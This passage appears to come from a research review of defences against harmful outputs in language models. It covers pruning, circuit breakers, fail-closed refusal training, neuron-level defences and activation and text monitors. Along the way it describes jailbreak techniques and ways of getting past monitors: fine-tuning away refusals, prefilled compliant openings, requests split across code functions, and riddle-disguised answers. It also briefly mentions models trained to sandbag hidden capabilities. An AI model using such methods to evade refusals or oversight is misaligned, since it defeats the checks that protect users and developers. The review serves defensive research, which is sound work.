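Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, and the models' harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT rose most of the way to those of unpruned models given the same training. Thirty examples cannot teach a model how to carry out hundreds of unrelated crimes, so the pruning must have left most of the knowledge in place.

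Those scores overstate the recovery. A second judge, a language model, rated how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions. The unpruned models received a median of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models scored lower. When asked to design a tool for generating fake reviews, unpruned Llama listed the tool's features, including invented names and photographs. Pruned Llama only named the tool and described its purpose in one sentence. StrongREJECT scored the first reply 0.95 and the second 0.81.

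Fine-tuning might have restored the old route by giving the pruned weights useful values again, or it might have strengthened a route that never used them. The results so far fit both. Three further tests would help to tell them apart:

- Hold the pruned weights at zero during fine-tuning. If the harmful answers return just as quickly, other weights can produce them.
- Fine-tune freely, then set the same weights to zero again. If the harmful answers disappear, the model was relying on the old weights.
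- Score all the weights again in the fine-tuned model and compare the new top group with the original one.

The first is the most useful to a defender because it keeps the block in place, as BLOCK-EM did. Even a clear recovery there might not mean the model has found a wholly separate route. The pruned weights are a tiny fraction of what the model uses to write a harmful answer, so fine-tuning might only need to make a small change that bypasses them.

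Whether a harmful behaviour returns through restored weights or through another route matters less when a model's weights are public. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on 30 examples recovers most of the behaviour either way, although the answers may be less useful. The difference matters more to a company that keeps its weights private, because prompts cannot restore a pruned weight but could activate another route.

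### A decisive step in the late MLP layers

If harmful answers depended on one late step, a developer could concentrate on that. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, argue that they do, and place the step in the MLP layers near the end of the network. They worked with six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and pairs of prompts such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and the same sentence with "book". For each component M, they copied its activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and computed

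IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Each P is the model's probabilities for the next token, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which can be at most 2. A positive value means that copying the component moved the model's prediction towards the harmless run's. The late MLP layers gave the largest positive values, around 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most attention layers gave values near zero, and the final layer's were negative.

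These results provide little evidence about harmful answers. They concern one token, and the two prompts differ in topic as well as in harm, so the late layers may just be where the model selects words related to books. In a closer look at the bomb and book pair, the top token changed from "calor" to "shelter", which is neither a refusal nor the start of a tutorial.

The layer-by-layer pattern also indicates a problem with the patch, which must have copied only part of the residual stream or matched up the wrong positions. Copying the whole stream at every position, at any layer, would reproduce the harmless run exactly, because later layers have no other source of information. The effect would then be equally large at every layer and never negative, but Ganguli and Moraffah report values near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the final layers.

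At the finest scale, no small block of neurons had a significant effect. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret this as evidence that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but it fits a signal spread over many neurons at least as well. Steering the late layers towards harmlessness improved the models' defence by only about 4%.

The pruning results also count against a late bottleneck. In Llama, removing the chosen weights from the second half of the network left the harmfulness score unchanged at 0.67. That experiment removed only a few weights from each layer, so late MLP layers could still contribute in other ways, but there is no good evidence yet that blocking them would be enough to prevent harmful outputs.

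### Circuit breakers

Developers built a defence on the assumption of a shared mechanism before anyone had used pruning to look for one. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attacks vary endlessly, but the internal state in which a model writes a harmful answer should be the same whichever attack led to it. A defence that disrupts this state would not need to anticipate the attack. They called their method Representation Rerouting. "Rerouting" here refers to what the defence does to activations, not to a harmful output returning by another route.

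The method trains a copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, with the requests removed in many cases so that the model's refusal doesn't come into play. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusals. If h is the original model's activation and h′ is the copy's on the same text, the two losses are

L_break = ReLU(cos(h, h′)) on harmful text

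L_keep = |h − h′| on ordinary text

Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). If the copy's is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, and so is the loss. If the copy's is (0, 1), the activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. The ReLU stops training from pushing the copy's activation further, towards the opposite direction. The later layers then receive an activation unlike the one they learned to turn into harmful text, and the model typically starts producing nonsense. Training starts with all the weight on L_break and gradually shifts until the two losses count equally. Zou and colleagues applied L_break at layers 10 and 20, and the procedure took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

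In the original results, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B. Scores on capability tests fell by less than 1%. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer had worked on Llama 84.9% of the time, and this fell to 3.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, a far smaller side effect than the pruned Llama showed on financial advice, although the two tests used different questions.

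A further experiment by Zou and colleagues suggested that the harmful state was not fully shared. They trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on, but in other categories it depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Protection from training on cybercrime, a narrow category, transferred less well than protection from training on the broad category of illegal activities. Pruning transferred more evenly across harms, perhaps because removing a weight affects every answer that uses it, whereas a trained block may act only on text like its training examples.

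Later evaluations did not support the strongest claims for circuit breakers. Orgad and colleagues list them among the defences that later work, including a 2024 re-examination by Schwinn and Geisler, found not to be robust. The attacks that succeed most clearly are optimised separately for each request and change the input vectors instead of the words. Circuit breakers still stop weaker attempts. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), models were trained to hide an ability unless given a password, and after circuit-breaking, even fine-tuning did not bring it out. According to the same paper, however, stronger embedding attacks do defeat circuit breakers as a defence against jailbreaks.

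As with the search for a way around a clamp, the success of such an attack is weak evidence that an ordinary prompt could do the same. It also doesn't fully settle whether harmful outputs depend on a shared internal state. The attack may have led the model to write harmful text from a different state, in which case the shared state was never necessary. Or it may have kept the circuit breaker from acting, so that the model returned to the old state and the block failed without any alternative route. Comparing the activations at layers 10 and 20 with the original model's during a successful attack would help distinguish these explanations. If the two sets of activations stayed nearly at right angles while the model wrote the harmful answer, the model would have used a different internal route.

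## Defences that build several independent blocks

A circuit breaker is a single block, so an input that stops it from acting may be enough to restore the harmful output. Engineers plan for such failures in other systems. For example, an electric lock fails closed if it stays locked when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong found that refusal in current models fails open. They propose training models to fail closed, so that refusal survives the loss of any one mechanism.

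Several mechanisms act as independent blocks only if each is strong enough to cause a refusal by itself. The two directions in the earlier example each contributed 0.7 to a score with a threshold of 1, so disabling either one would prevent a refusal. If training raised each contribution to 1.2, either direction could cause a refusal alone, and an attacker would have to disable both.

### Training a model to refuse without its earlier directions

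The method of Coalson and Hong repeats three steps, for ten rounds in their main experiments:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search uses the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, starting from the difference in means.
2. Add this direction to a list. Whenever the model reads a harmful request in training, remove every direction on the list from its activations, at all layers and token positions.
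3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests anyway. Train it on harmless requests too, with nothing removed, to answer as it did originally.

In the first round, the model cannot use its original refusal direction, so it has to learn to refuse in another way. The second round looks for a direction in what the model learned, removes it along with the original, and trains the model again.

The removal step is

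h′ = h − QQᵀh

where h is the activation and the columns of Q are vectors of length one, at right angles to each other, that span all the directions on the list. Q is needed because removing overlapping directions one after another can bring back part of an earlier one. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3, 4, 5). Removing the first leaves (0, 4, 5). Removing the second from that leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again has a component along the first. Removing both together leaves (0, 0, 5).

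Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_safe = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens, directions removed)

L_util = Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_trained)

The first loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token y of a refusal, even without the listed directions. The second loss is low when the model's predictions on harmless requests match the original model's. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, and the original model wrote nearly all the target replies. Without the second loss, Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8% of harmless requests.

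The algorithm barely requires new directions to differ from earlier ones. It accepts a direction of length one if the part outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a near copy could pass. Experiments on the trained model are needed to determine whether the directions work independently.

### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 200 harmful requests, using six jailbreaks. Three of the jailbreaks search for a prompt that works on a particular model, and the researchers reran the search against every defended model. The other three use fixed templates, persuasive rewording or scrambled word order.

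The table compares the method with four other training defences. The last column averages the results of two tests, one with ordinary requests and one with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training defence | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Resisting altered input vectors (CAT) | 4.5% | 70.5% |
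| Resisting altered activations (LAT) | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| Refusing without one direction (DeepRefusal) | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 88.5% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success rate, but it beat LAT by only 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). LAT does not build separate refusal directions, so the comparison gives little reason to think that training a model to have several blocks resists these attacks better than other good training does.

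The advantage on harmless requests is larger and comes mostly from XSTest, where fail-closed models answered 79.6% of prompts on average, compared with 92.4% for the original models. The fail-closed training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped. Even so, the share of test prompts that Llama 2 7B answered fell from 72% to 46%.

A fairer test of the principle changes only the removal step. When the researchers removed just the latest direction in each round, instead of that direction and all the earlier ones, the attack success rate in Gemma 2 2B was about five times as high as with the full method. With the full method, the rate kept falling until the seventh round. This is better evidence that removing the earlier directions helps, though it comes from one small model.

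The weakest result was in Gemma 2 9B, where scrambling the word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%. In a version of the same model trained to refuse after harmful openings, the attack lowered the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82.0% of the time. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction while the model wrote its reply, the attack never succeeded. When they used a random vector of the same length instead, it succeeded 80.0% of the time. Earlier measurements had shown only a correlation between jailbreaks and a weaker refusal direction, but in this model the weaker direction appears to be why this attack worked.

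Attackers who can try many times succeed more often. Another attack makes up to 7,200 random variations of a request and succeeds if any of them works. Fail-closed training reduced its success rate from 98% to 14% in Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% in Gemma 2 2B, but both rates are still well above the 1.6% average for the main attacks.

### Whether the new directions are independent

To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions from Llama 3 8B one after another, without restoring the earlier ones. With all ten removed, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. In the version trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, the rate rose to 97%.

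This shows that the model can refuse without any of the ten directions. It is weaker evidence about what each direction can do, because the last round of training teaches the model to refuse with all ten removed, which is almost the same condition as the test. Refusal in the test may therefore depend on an eleventh mechanism. To test one direction's strength, researchers would have to disable everything else, including any such mechanism.

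Another experiment found some evidence of such a mechanism. The researchers computed a single refusal direction by optimisation and removed it. Harmful answers rose to 17% in the defended Llama 3 8B, far more than when they removed all ten training directions. The undefended model's rate was 93%, so the defended one is much closer to failing closed, but removing one well-chosen direction still weakens it noticeably. In the other three models tested this way, the rate was at most 1.5%.

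Adding each direction to the model's activations on harmless requests tests whether it is enough on its own to cause refusal. In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten directions cut the share of requests the model answered to below 80%, and three of those cut it to below 10%. In each of the two Gemma models, two directions cut it to below 10%. So training produces more than one direction that can cause refusal, but far fewer than ten. As with the earlier cones of refusal directions, a direction that causes refusal when added may be too weak at its ordinary level to do so alone.

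The last five directions were nearly inactive in Llama 3 8B on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may build refusal in non-linear ways that a search for directions misses. The first five were active on harmful requests, and they weakened together under attack. One attack lowered all five by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks lowered the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the remaining three by 25% to 45%.

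The researchers take this to confirm that the model fails closed, because no attack suppressed every direction. This reasonably explains why most attacks failed. But in the same results, a single prompt can weaken all five active directions at once, and they survived these attacks because enough of each remained. The directions are therefore not independent in the sense that matters most to a defender.

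### Spreading refusal across neurons

An attacker with a model's weights can delete neurons as well as directions. Three related defences are meant to keep refusal working after such deletion by training more neurons to support it. They differ mainly in how they treat the existing safety neurons during training.

SafeNeuron, a 2026 method, finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, freezes their weights, and trains the rest of the network to prefer safe replies. Because the frozen neurons stay active during this training, they can still produce refusals, which leaves the other neurons with little pressure to learn to refuse.

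*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests without relying on its safety neurons. The method picks these neurons once, using probes on the original model. It then sets them to zero for the first 50 tokens whenever the model trains on a harmful request, so the model must learn to refuse using the rest of the network. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one, on which the model keeps all its neurons active and learns to match the original model's answer. Training needs only about 600 such pairs.

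This study has unusually clear controls. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered after the researchers reselected and deleted its safety neurons.

| Neurons set to zero in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random neurons, same number | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Safety neurons | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The protection came from training without the particular neurons that supported refusal. Extra refusal training alone did little, as did damaging the network at random. Leaving out the harmless examples gave counts as low as the full method did, but then 27 to 73 of 100 replies to maths problems contained refusal phrases.

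After deletion, the original versions of the ten models answered between 80 and 279 of the requests, and the trained versions answered between 1 and 44. The figures for SafeNeuron, which Ying and colleagues took from the SafeNeuron paper, ranged from 20 to 270. The training protected the larger Qwen models less well, with the 7-billion-parameter version answering 35 requests and the 14-billion one answering 44. Some models also became less capable. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 33% to 26%.

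The defence might simply have spread refusal over more neurons than the attack deletes. Ying and colleagues checked this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama by deleting increasing shares of the highest-ranked neurons. With 5% deleted, a classifier judged 18 of the 313 replies harmful, and a third of the replies were no longer meaningful. With 10% deleted, none were meaningful, yet the classifier still judged 16 harmful, so some of the 18 may be false alarms too. In this model, the deletions destroyed the ability to give meaningful replies before they removed refusal. A second deletion method, which picks neurons by a different rule over five rounds, got harmful answers to at most 6% of a standard set of requests in four separately trained models.

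All this concerns one kind of attack. Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude retraining and unrestricted weight edits, and make no claim about attacks that remove directions from the residual stream.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, address a weakness in choosing the neurons only once. As training moves refusal to new neurons, the old list goes out of date, so their method fits new probes every 200 steps and sets the current top 5% in each layer to zero. Its safety loss has three parts:

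L_safe = L_ref + L_ref(neurons removed) + KL(p_removed ‖ p_full)

The first two parts teach the model to refuse with and without its safety neurons, and the third keeps its predictions in the two cases close. The model learns an ordinary task at the same time. When the safety and task gradients conflict, the method picks one at random and removes the component that opposes the other.

Gao and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against five jailbreaks and one neuron-deletion attack. After the models were trained on a sentiment task, no jailbreak succeeded more than 1% of the time. Deleting neurons produced harmful answers to 81% to 89% of requests in undefended models, 21% to 28% with SafeNeuron, and 2% to 4% with NeuronGuard. Replacing NeuronGuard's list with SafeNeuron's fixed one raised the rate in Llama from 4% to 29%, which supports the researchers' case for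 refreshing the list. Task performance usually fell only slightly, though Qwen's accuracy on maths problems was 58%, compared with 65% without a defence.

NeuronGuard also comes with a theorem, which proves less than it appears to. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α, and that exploiting any one of them is enough. The chance of success is then

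P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

With α = 0.05 and 20 neurons, P is 64%. If the defence puts half the neurons out of the attacker's reach by setting them to zero, P falls to 40%. But the finished model runs with all its neurons active, so the attacker can reach them again. The formula also treats every additional safety neuron as another weakness, so with 40 neurons P would be 87%. In a redundant system, the attacker would have to disable all or most of the neurons, and adding more would help the defender. The experiments therefore support NeuronGuard much better than the theorem does.

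### Cutting a traced path

The methods so far add blocks on the side of refusal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, work on the harmful computation itself. They argue that suppressing isolated neurons or features fails because harmful content travels through many layers, and that a defence should follow it and intervene along the way. TraceRouter does this without retraining the model:

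1. Find the layer where harmful content first stands out. The measure is how much attention links a sensitive modifier to its noun, minus how much attention changes elsewhere in the prompt, and the method takes the first layer where this peaks.
2. Train an SAE on that layer, pick the features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and use the SAE's decoder to find the neurons those features correspond to. These are the source neurons.
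3. Set the source neurons to zero and measure how every neuron in later layers responds. Each gets an influence score f·μ·Δ, where f is how often it is active, μ is its average activation when active, and Δ is how much it changes.
4. While the model runs, weaken the later neurons with the highest scores.

The last step scales those neurons' activations Z by 1 − λ and leaves the others alone:

Z′ = (1 − λ)·Z on the path, Z′ = Z elsewhere

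Shi and colleagues describe this as severing the path, which would be accurate at λ = 1. But λ = 2 worked best in their tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. At that value, an activation of 3 becomes −3, so the intervention reverses the signal instead of removing it. Some of the protection could therefore come from steering the model away from harmful content rather than from blocking a route to it.

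Across five kinds of jailbreak, the defence reportedly raised the share of failed attacks from 63.2% to 99.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 6.6% to 98.8% in Mistral 7B. In the same comparison, circuit breakers reached 97.4% in Llama and 90.6% in Mistral. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point, but such a test is a poor measure of whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

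The claim against local suppression is based on comparing the full method with a version that suppresses only the source neurons. The full method better protected image generators, language models and models that read images. But it also changes more neurons in more layers, so its advantage might come from the amount of suppression rather than the tracing. In Stable Diffusion, suppressing random paths of matching size made the model less safe, which rules out the possibility that any large intervention would work. A closer control would suppress the same number of neurons, choosing ones in each layer that respond to harmful prompts without tracing how neurons influence one another.

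If tracing does matter, it suggests redundancy upstream, with harmful signals reaching the later neurons from elsewhere as well as from the source neurons. Suppressing the later neurons added a good deal to the effect of silencing the sources. It would have added little if the sources were the only input, because silencing them would already have stopped the harmful signal. This fits the picture of several inputs that converge on a shared later stage.

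TraceRouter still starts from the features of one SAE at one layer. Cutting a path in many places makes the signal less likely to get through on that path, but a second path that avoids all the cuts would stay open. The clamp experiments by Cui and colleagues showed that changes outside what an SAE captures can restore a suppressed behaviour. Repeating the trace on the defended model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature selection, would show whether the signal takes a new path under attack.

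### When one cause disables every block

Suppose a model has n blocks and each fails on a share p of attacks. If the failures are independent, all of them fail together on a share pⁿ. Five blocks that each fail 10% of the time would all fail on only 0.001% of attacks. But if a share c of attacks disables every block at once, the total is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c is 2%, the five blocks fail on just over 2% of attacks, and a sixth would make almost no difference. Once there are a few blocks, reducing c helps a defender more than adding another block.

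Fail-closed training itself provides the clearest example of a shared cause. When an attacker supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply, the defended Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests. The same model had resisted ordinary jailbreaks best, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, and had kept refusing after all ten directions were removed. A refusal that depends on how the reply begins can fail even when its many internal mechanisms are all intact. In both Gemma models and in Qwen, the rate stayed at or below 5.5%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training against supplied openings as well.

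Refusal mechanisms can also fail together when the model doesn't recognise harm, because every one of them needs some signal that a request is harmful, much as A and B in the earlier example both depended on the upstream unit U. In several of the successful attacks that Coalson and Hong examined, the attacker had hidden the request's purpose in a fictional task, and the model did not seem to recognise it. Adding more refusal mechanisms that depend on the same signal would not stop such attacks. Training could also create extra ways of detecting harm, and Coalson and Hong suggest that their training may have done so, but their tests on directions don't separate detection from refusal.

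Fine-tuning could also alter every block, because they are all in the same weights. It would be worth testing whether redundant refusal takes longer to undo than ordinary refusal, especially for models with public weights. A monitor outside the model would avoid this weakness, though it could still miss the same disguised requests.

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from attacks that existed before them. Coalson and Hong, and separately Ying and colleagues, reran attacks on the defended model. This is better than reusing old prompts or an old list of neurons, but it leaves the attack's goal unchanged. A search for any prompt that gets a compliant reply may find one that disables several blocks, but it doesn't specifically reward weakening them together. Gao and colleagues built two attacks with full knowledge of their defence, NeuronGuard. They report that it remained robust while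 the other defences were highly vulnerable. Since the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, an independent attempt would be stronger evidence.

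## Monitoring the routes that a block leaves open

A monitor checks a model as it runs and raises an alarm when it detects harm, so that the developer can stop the reply or review it. It can sometimes catch a harmful answer that gets past every block, because it does not have to change the computation that produces the answer. All routes to that answer end in the same text, so a monitor that reads the text can cover them all.

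A monitor that reads the model's internals may cover only one route. In the two-unit example, a developer might block unit A and also monitor it for signs of harm. If the harmful output then returns through unit B, A stays at zero and the monitor raises no alarm. A developer who knew about B could monitor it too, and conditional co-ablation is one way to find such backups.

### What a monitor can read

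| What the monitor reads | When it can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Before the reply | Disguised requests, and harmful replies to harmless requests |
| The model's recognition of harm | Before the reply | Requests that the model does not recognise as harmful |
| The model's plan to refuse or comply | Before the reply | Requests that the model is fully willing to answer |
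| The reply as it forms | During the reply | Text that looks harmless out of context |
| The finished reply | After the reply | The same disguises, and harm done while the user read along |

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request at its last token, and the decision to refuse at the last token before the reply, after a few fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. A monitor can therefore read recognition and plan separately. A monitor that reads the plan treats a coming refusal as a sign of harm, so anything that keeps the model from deciding to refuse also keeps the monitor from flagging the request.

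Monitoring requests does not help against emergent misalignment, where a model gives harmful replies to ordinary questions. Monitors trained on known attacks can also fail on new ones. For example, Kirch and colleagues' probes failed on jailbreaks held out of training.

### Monitors that developers use

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Both were language models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. The system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

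*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past classifiers. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request across several functions in a code file, and the model reassembles it. In the other, the model disguises its answer. In the paper's example, a riddle refers to the ingredients of hydrochloric acid as "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", so the reply looks harmless to a classifier that is not given the riddle.

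Such disguises can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the output. A monitor can therefore reduce harm even when attackers get past it, because the methods they have to use give worse answers. The difference between the two attacks' scores also suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

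Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. They paid red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for jailbreaks that worked on more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The improvement is uncertain because there were so few cases. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time.

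The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers built a cheaper system in stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange, using activations that the model has already computed. The score is p = σ(w·ψ + b), where ψ is the activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. Training averages the score over a window of tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm.
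2. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a classifier that reads the text. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* puts their share at about 5.5%.
3. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

When the researchers ran this system alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is strong evidence that the system protects against a narrow set of harms, but it does not prove that no such jailbreak exists. An earlier staged version without probes also survived the paid testing, but experts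 outside that programme then broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Probes and text classifiers seem to catch partly different attacks, as Cunningham and colleagues found on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a study in which probes defended better than language-model monitors against requests written in cipher. This is probably because the model must decode the cipher to answer the request, so the meaning appears in its activations even when a separate monitor can't read the text.

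In 2025, Anthropic reported that a monitor that reused the model's activations and required one extra layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% computational overhead. The test attacks had targeted other classifiers, so the researchers warned against taking the result at face value until someone had attacked this monitor directly.

### Reading hidden states during the reply

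*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor designed to raise an alarm before harmful text appears. It reads the activations of a single layer, the eighth from the end, and computes three scores at each token:

- The hazard score f is high when harmful text is about to begin. In training, a token counted as positive if the harmful passage started there or within a set number of tokens.
- The support score c is high when the reply looks like safe help, which includes refusing and calming someone down.
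- The drift score r measures whether the activations have moved away from those of the prompt in an unsafe direction. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt.

The monitor combines and smooths them:

g = f − αc + βr

m = 0.3g + 0.7 × (previous m)

Here α and β set the weights of the support and drift scores. The monitor raises an alarm when m reaches a threshold. If g jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, m is 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 at the first three tokens, so a threshold of 0.6 triggers the alarm at the third.

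AERIC reads every token, so it can respond to a reply that starts safely and turns harmful. It can also detect some harm that arises in the layers after the one it reads, because a harmful word produced by those layers becomes input to the model and affects the activations at the next token.

The researchers tested AERIC on two sets of conversations in which the harm is implicit. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

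| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the reply as it appears. Its confidence interval overlaps AERIC's, so AERIC's lead in accuracy is uncertain. AERIC's speed advantage is much clearer, since it slowed generation by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Much of AERIC's ability to detect bad advice came from its support score, which detects good advice. With the hazard score alone, AUROC on Harmful Advice was 0.687, and adding the support score raised it to 0.843.

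The early-warning results are harder to interpret, although they look more impressive. On 320 harmful requests, AERIC raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of Qwen3-8B's reply 64.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. These rates count alarms on all replies, whether the model complied or refused. An alarm on a refusal prevents no harm, and a monitor designed to detect only harmful content should not raise one. AERIC also raised most of its alarms within the first eight tokens, by which point it had flagged 57.5% of replies, so it may have been responding mainly to the request or a coming refusal.

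The comparison also let AERIC raise more false alarms. Its threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe examples, while the other monitors used their standard settings. Any monitor can catch more harmful examples by flagging more examples overall, so a fair comparison requires equal false-alarm rates.

### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading a model's activations before it begins its reply. They ran the tests on 15 open models and used each model's own refusals as the baseline.

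Their test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all with misleading wording. Some harmful requests included a respectable-sounding justification or a jailbreak. Some harmless ones contained alarming words. For example, one asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

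| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Text classifier with the probe's training examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard, a monitor by Zhao and colleagues, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Using activations from the end of the request, where it should detect the model's recognition of harm, it was worse at identifying harmful prompts than checking whether the model refused. The probe did about as well as a text classifier with no access to the model. Using activations from just before the reply, Latent Guard did better than the refusal check, so the researchers tested whether it was detecting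 harmfulness there or the model's upcoming refusal.

Their test uses prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Let π_A be the probability that model A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered, and define π_B in the same way for model B. The statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

On these prompts, B answers every prompt that A refuses. If both monitors measured only how harmful a prompt looks, they would rank the prompts identically. A ranking that matched A's refusals 70% of the time would then match B's only 30% of the time, and Π would be zero. If each monitor instead matched its own model's refusals 72% of the time, Π would be 0.44.

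Readings at the end of the request had values between 0.05 and 0.15. Latent Guard, read just before the reply, had a value of 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Every reading with a value of at least 0.25 caught more than the model's refusals did, and no reading at 0.18 or below did so reliably. The monitors that caught more than the refusals were therefore detecting the model's plan to refuse.

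A reading of the plan can catch more harmful requests than the refusal itself because it is graded, so it can flag a request that the model nearly refused. But part of the gain comes from the researchers counting refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The models' true refusal rate was therefore higher than 32%, and the 44% monitor's lead was smaller than it looks.

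The general result also varies with how the request is worded. When a harmful request came with a justification, the models refused 4.7%, while some readings at the end of the request caught as many as 26%. When requests were reworded with slang or misspellings, the models refused 64.8%, and most readings at that position caught fewer. The study covers fairly simple monitors at two positions before the reply, so it does not show how well a monitor works while the model is writing.

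### Whether a monitor needs the original activations

A monitor that reads a model's activations might succeed because it detects the computation that led to the behaviour, or just because the activations represent the text well. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) presents controls designed to separate these explanations.

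In their main task, a user hinted at an answer, and a model then judged whether the writer of a forum story was in the wrong. The researchers trained monitors to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. One monitor learned from activations from the original run. The others learned from activations from altered runs, in which the same model read a paraphrase, the same text in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an extra system prompt. These monitors still had to predict what had happened in the original run.

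For Qwen3-14B, AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the new format or the extra prompt, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. The original activations did best across all four models, and also in a second task about instructions hidden in code submissions, but they beat the strongest control by at most 0.014. They helped more on examples where paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour.

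This small advantage can be good for a defender, because a monitor that works almost as well on another run of similar text does not depend on one particular route, so rerouting may not defeat it. But a developer who wants to detect an unusual route behind ordinary-looking text needs information from the original run, and a high AUROC alone does not show that a monitor uses that information. Neither task involved harmful requests, and the models chose between two one-token answers, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for long harmful replies.

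### Harmful replies beneath a sampled refusal

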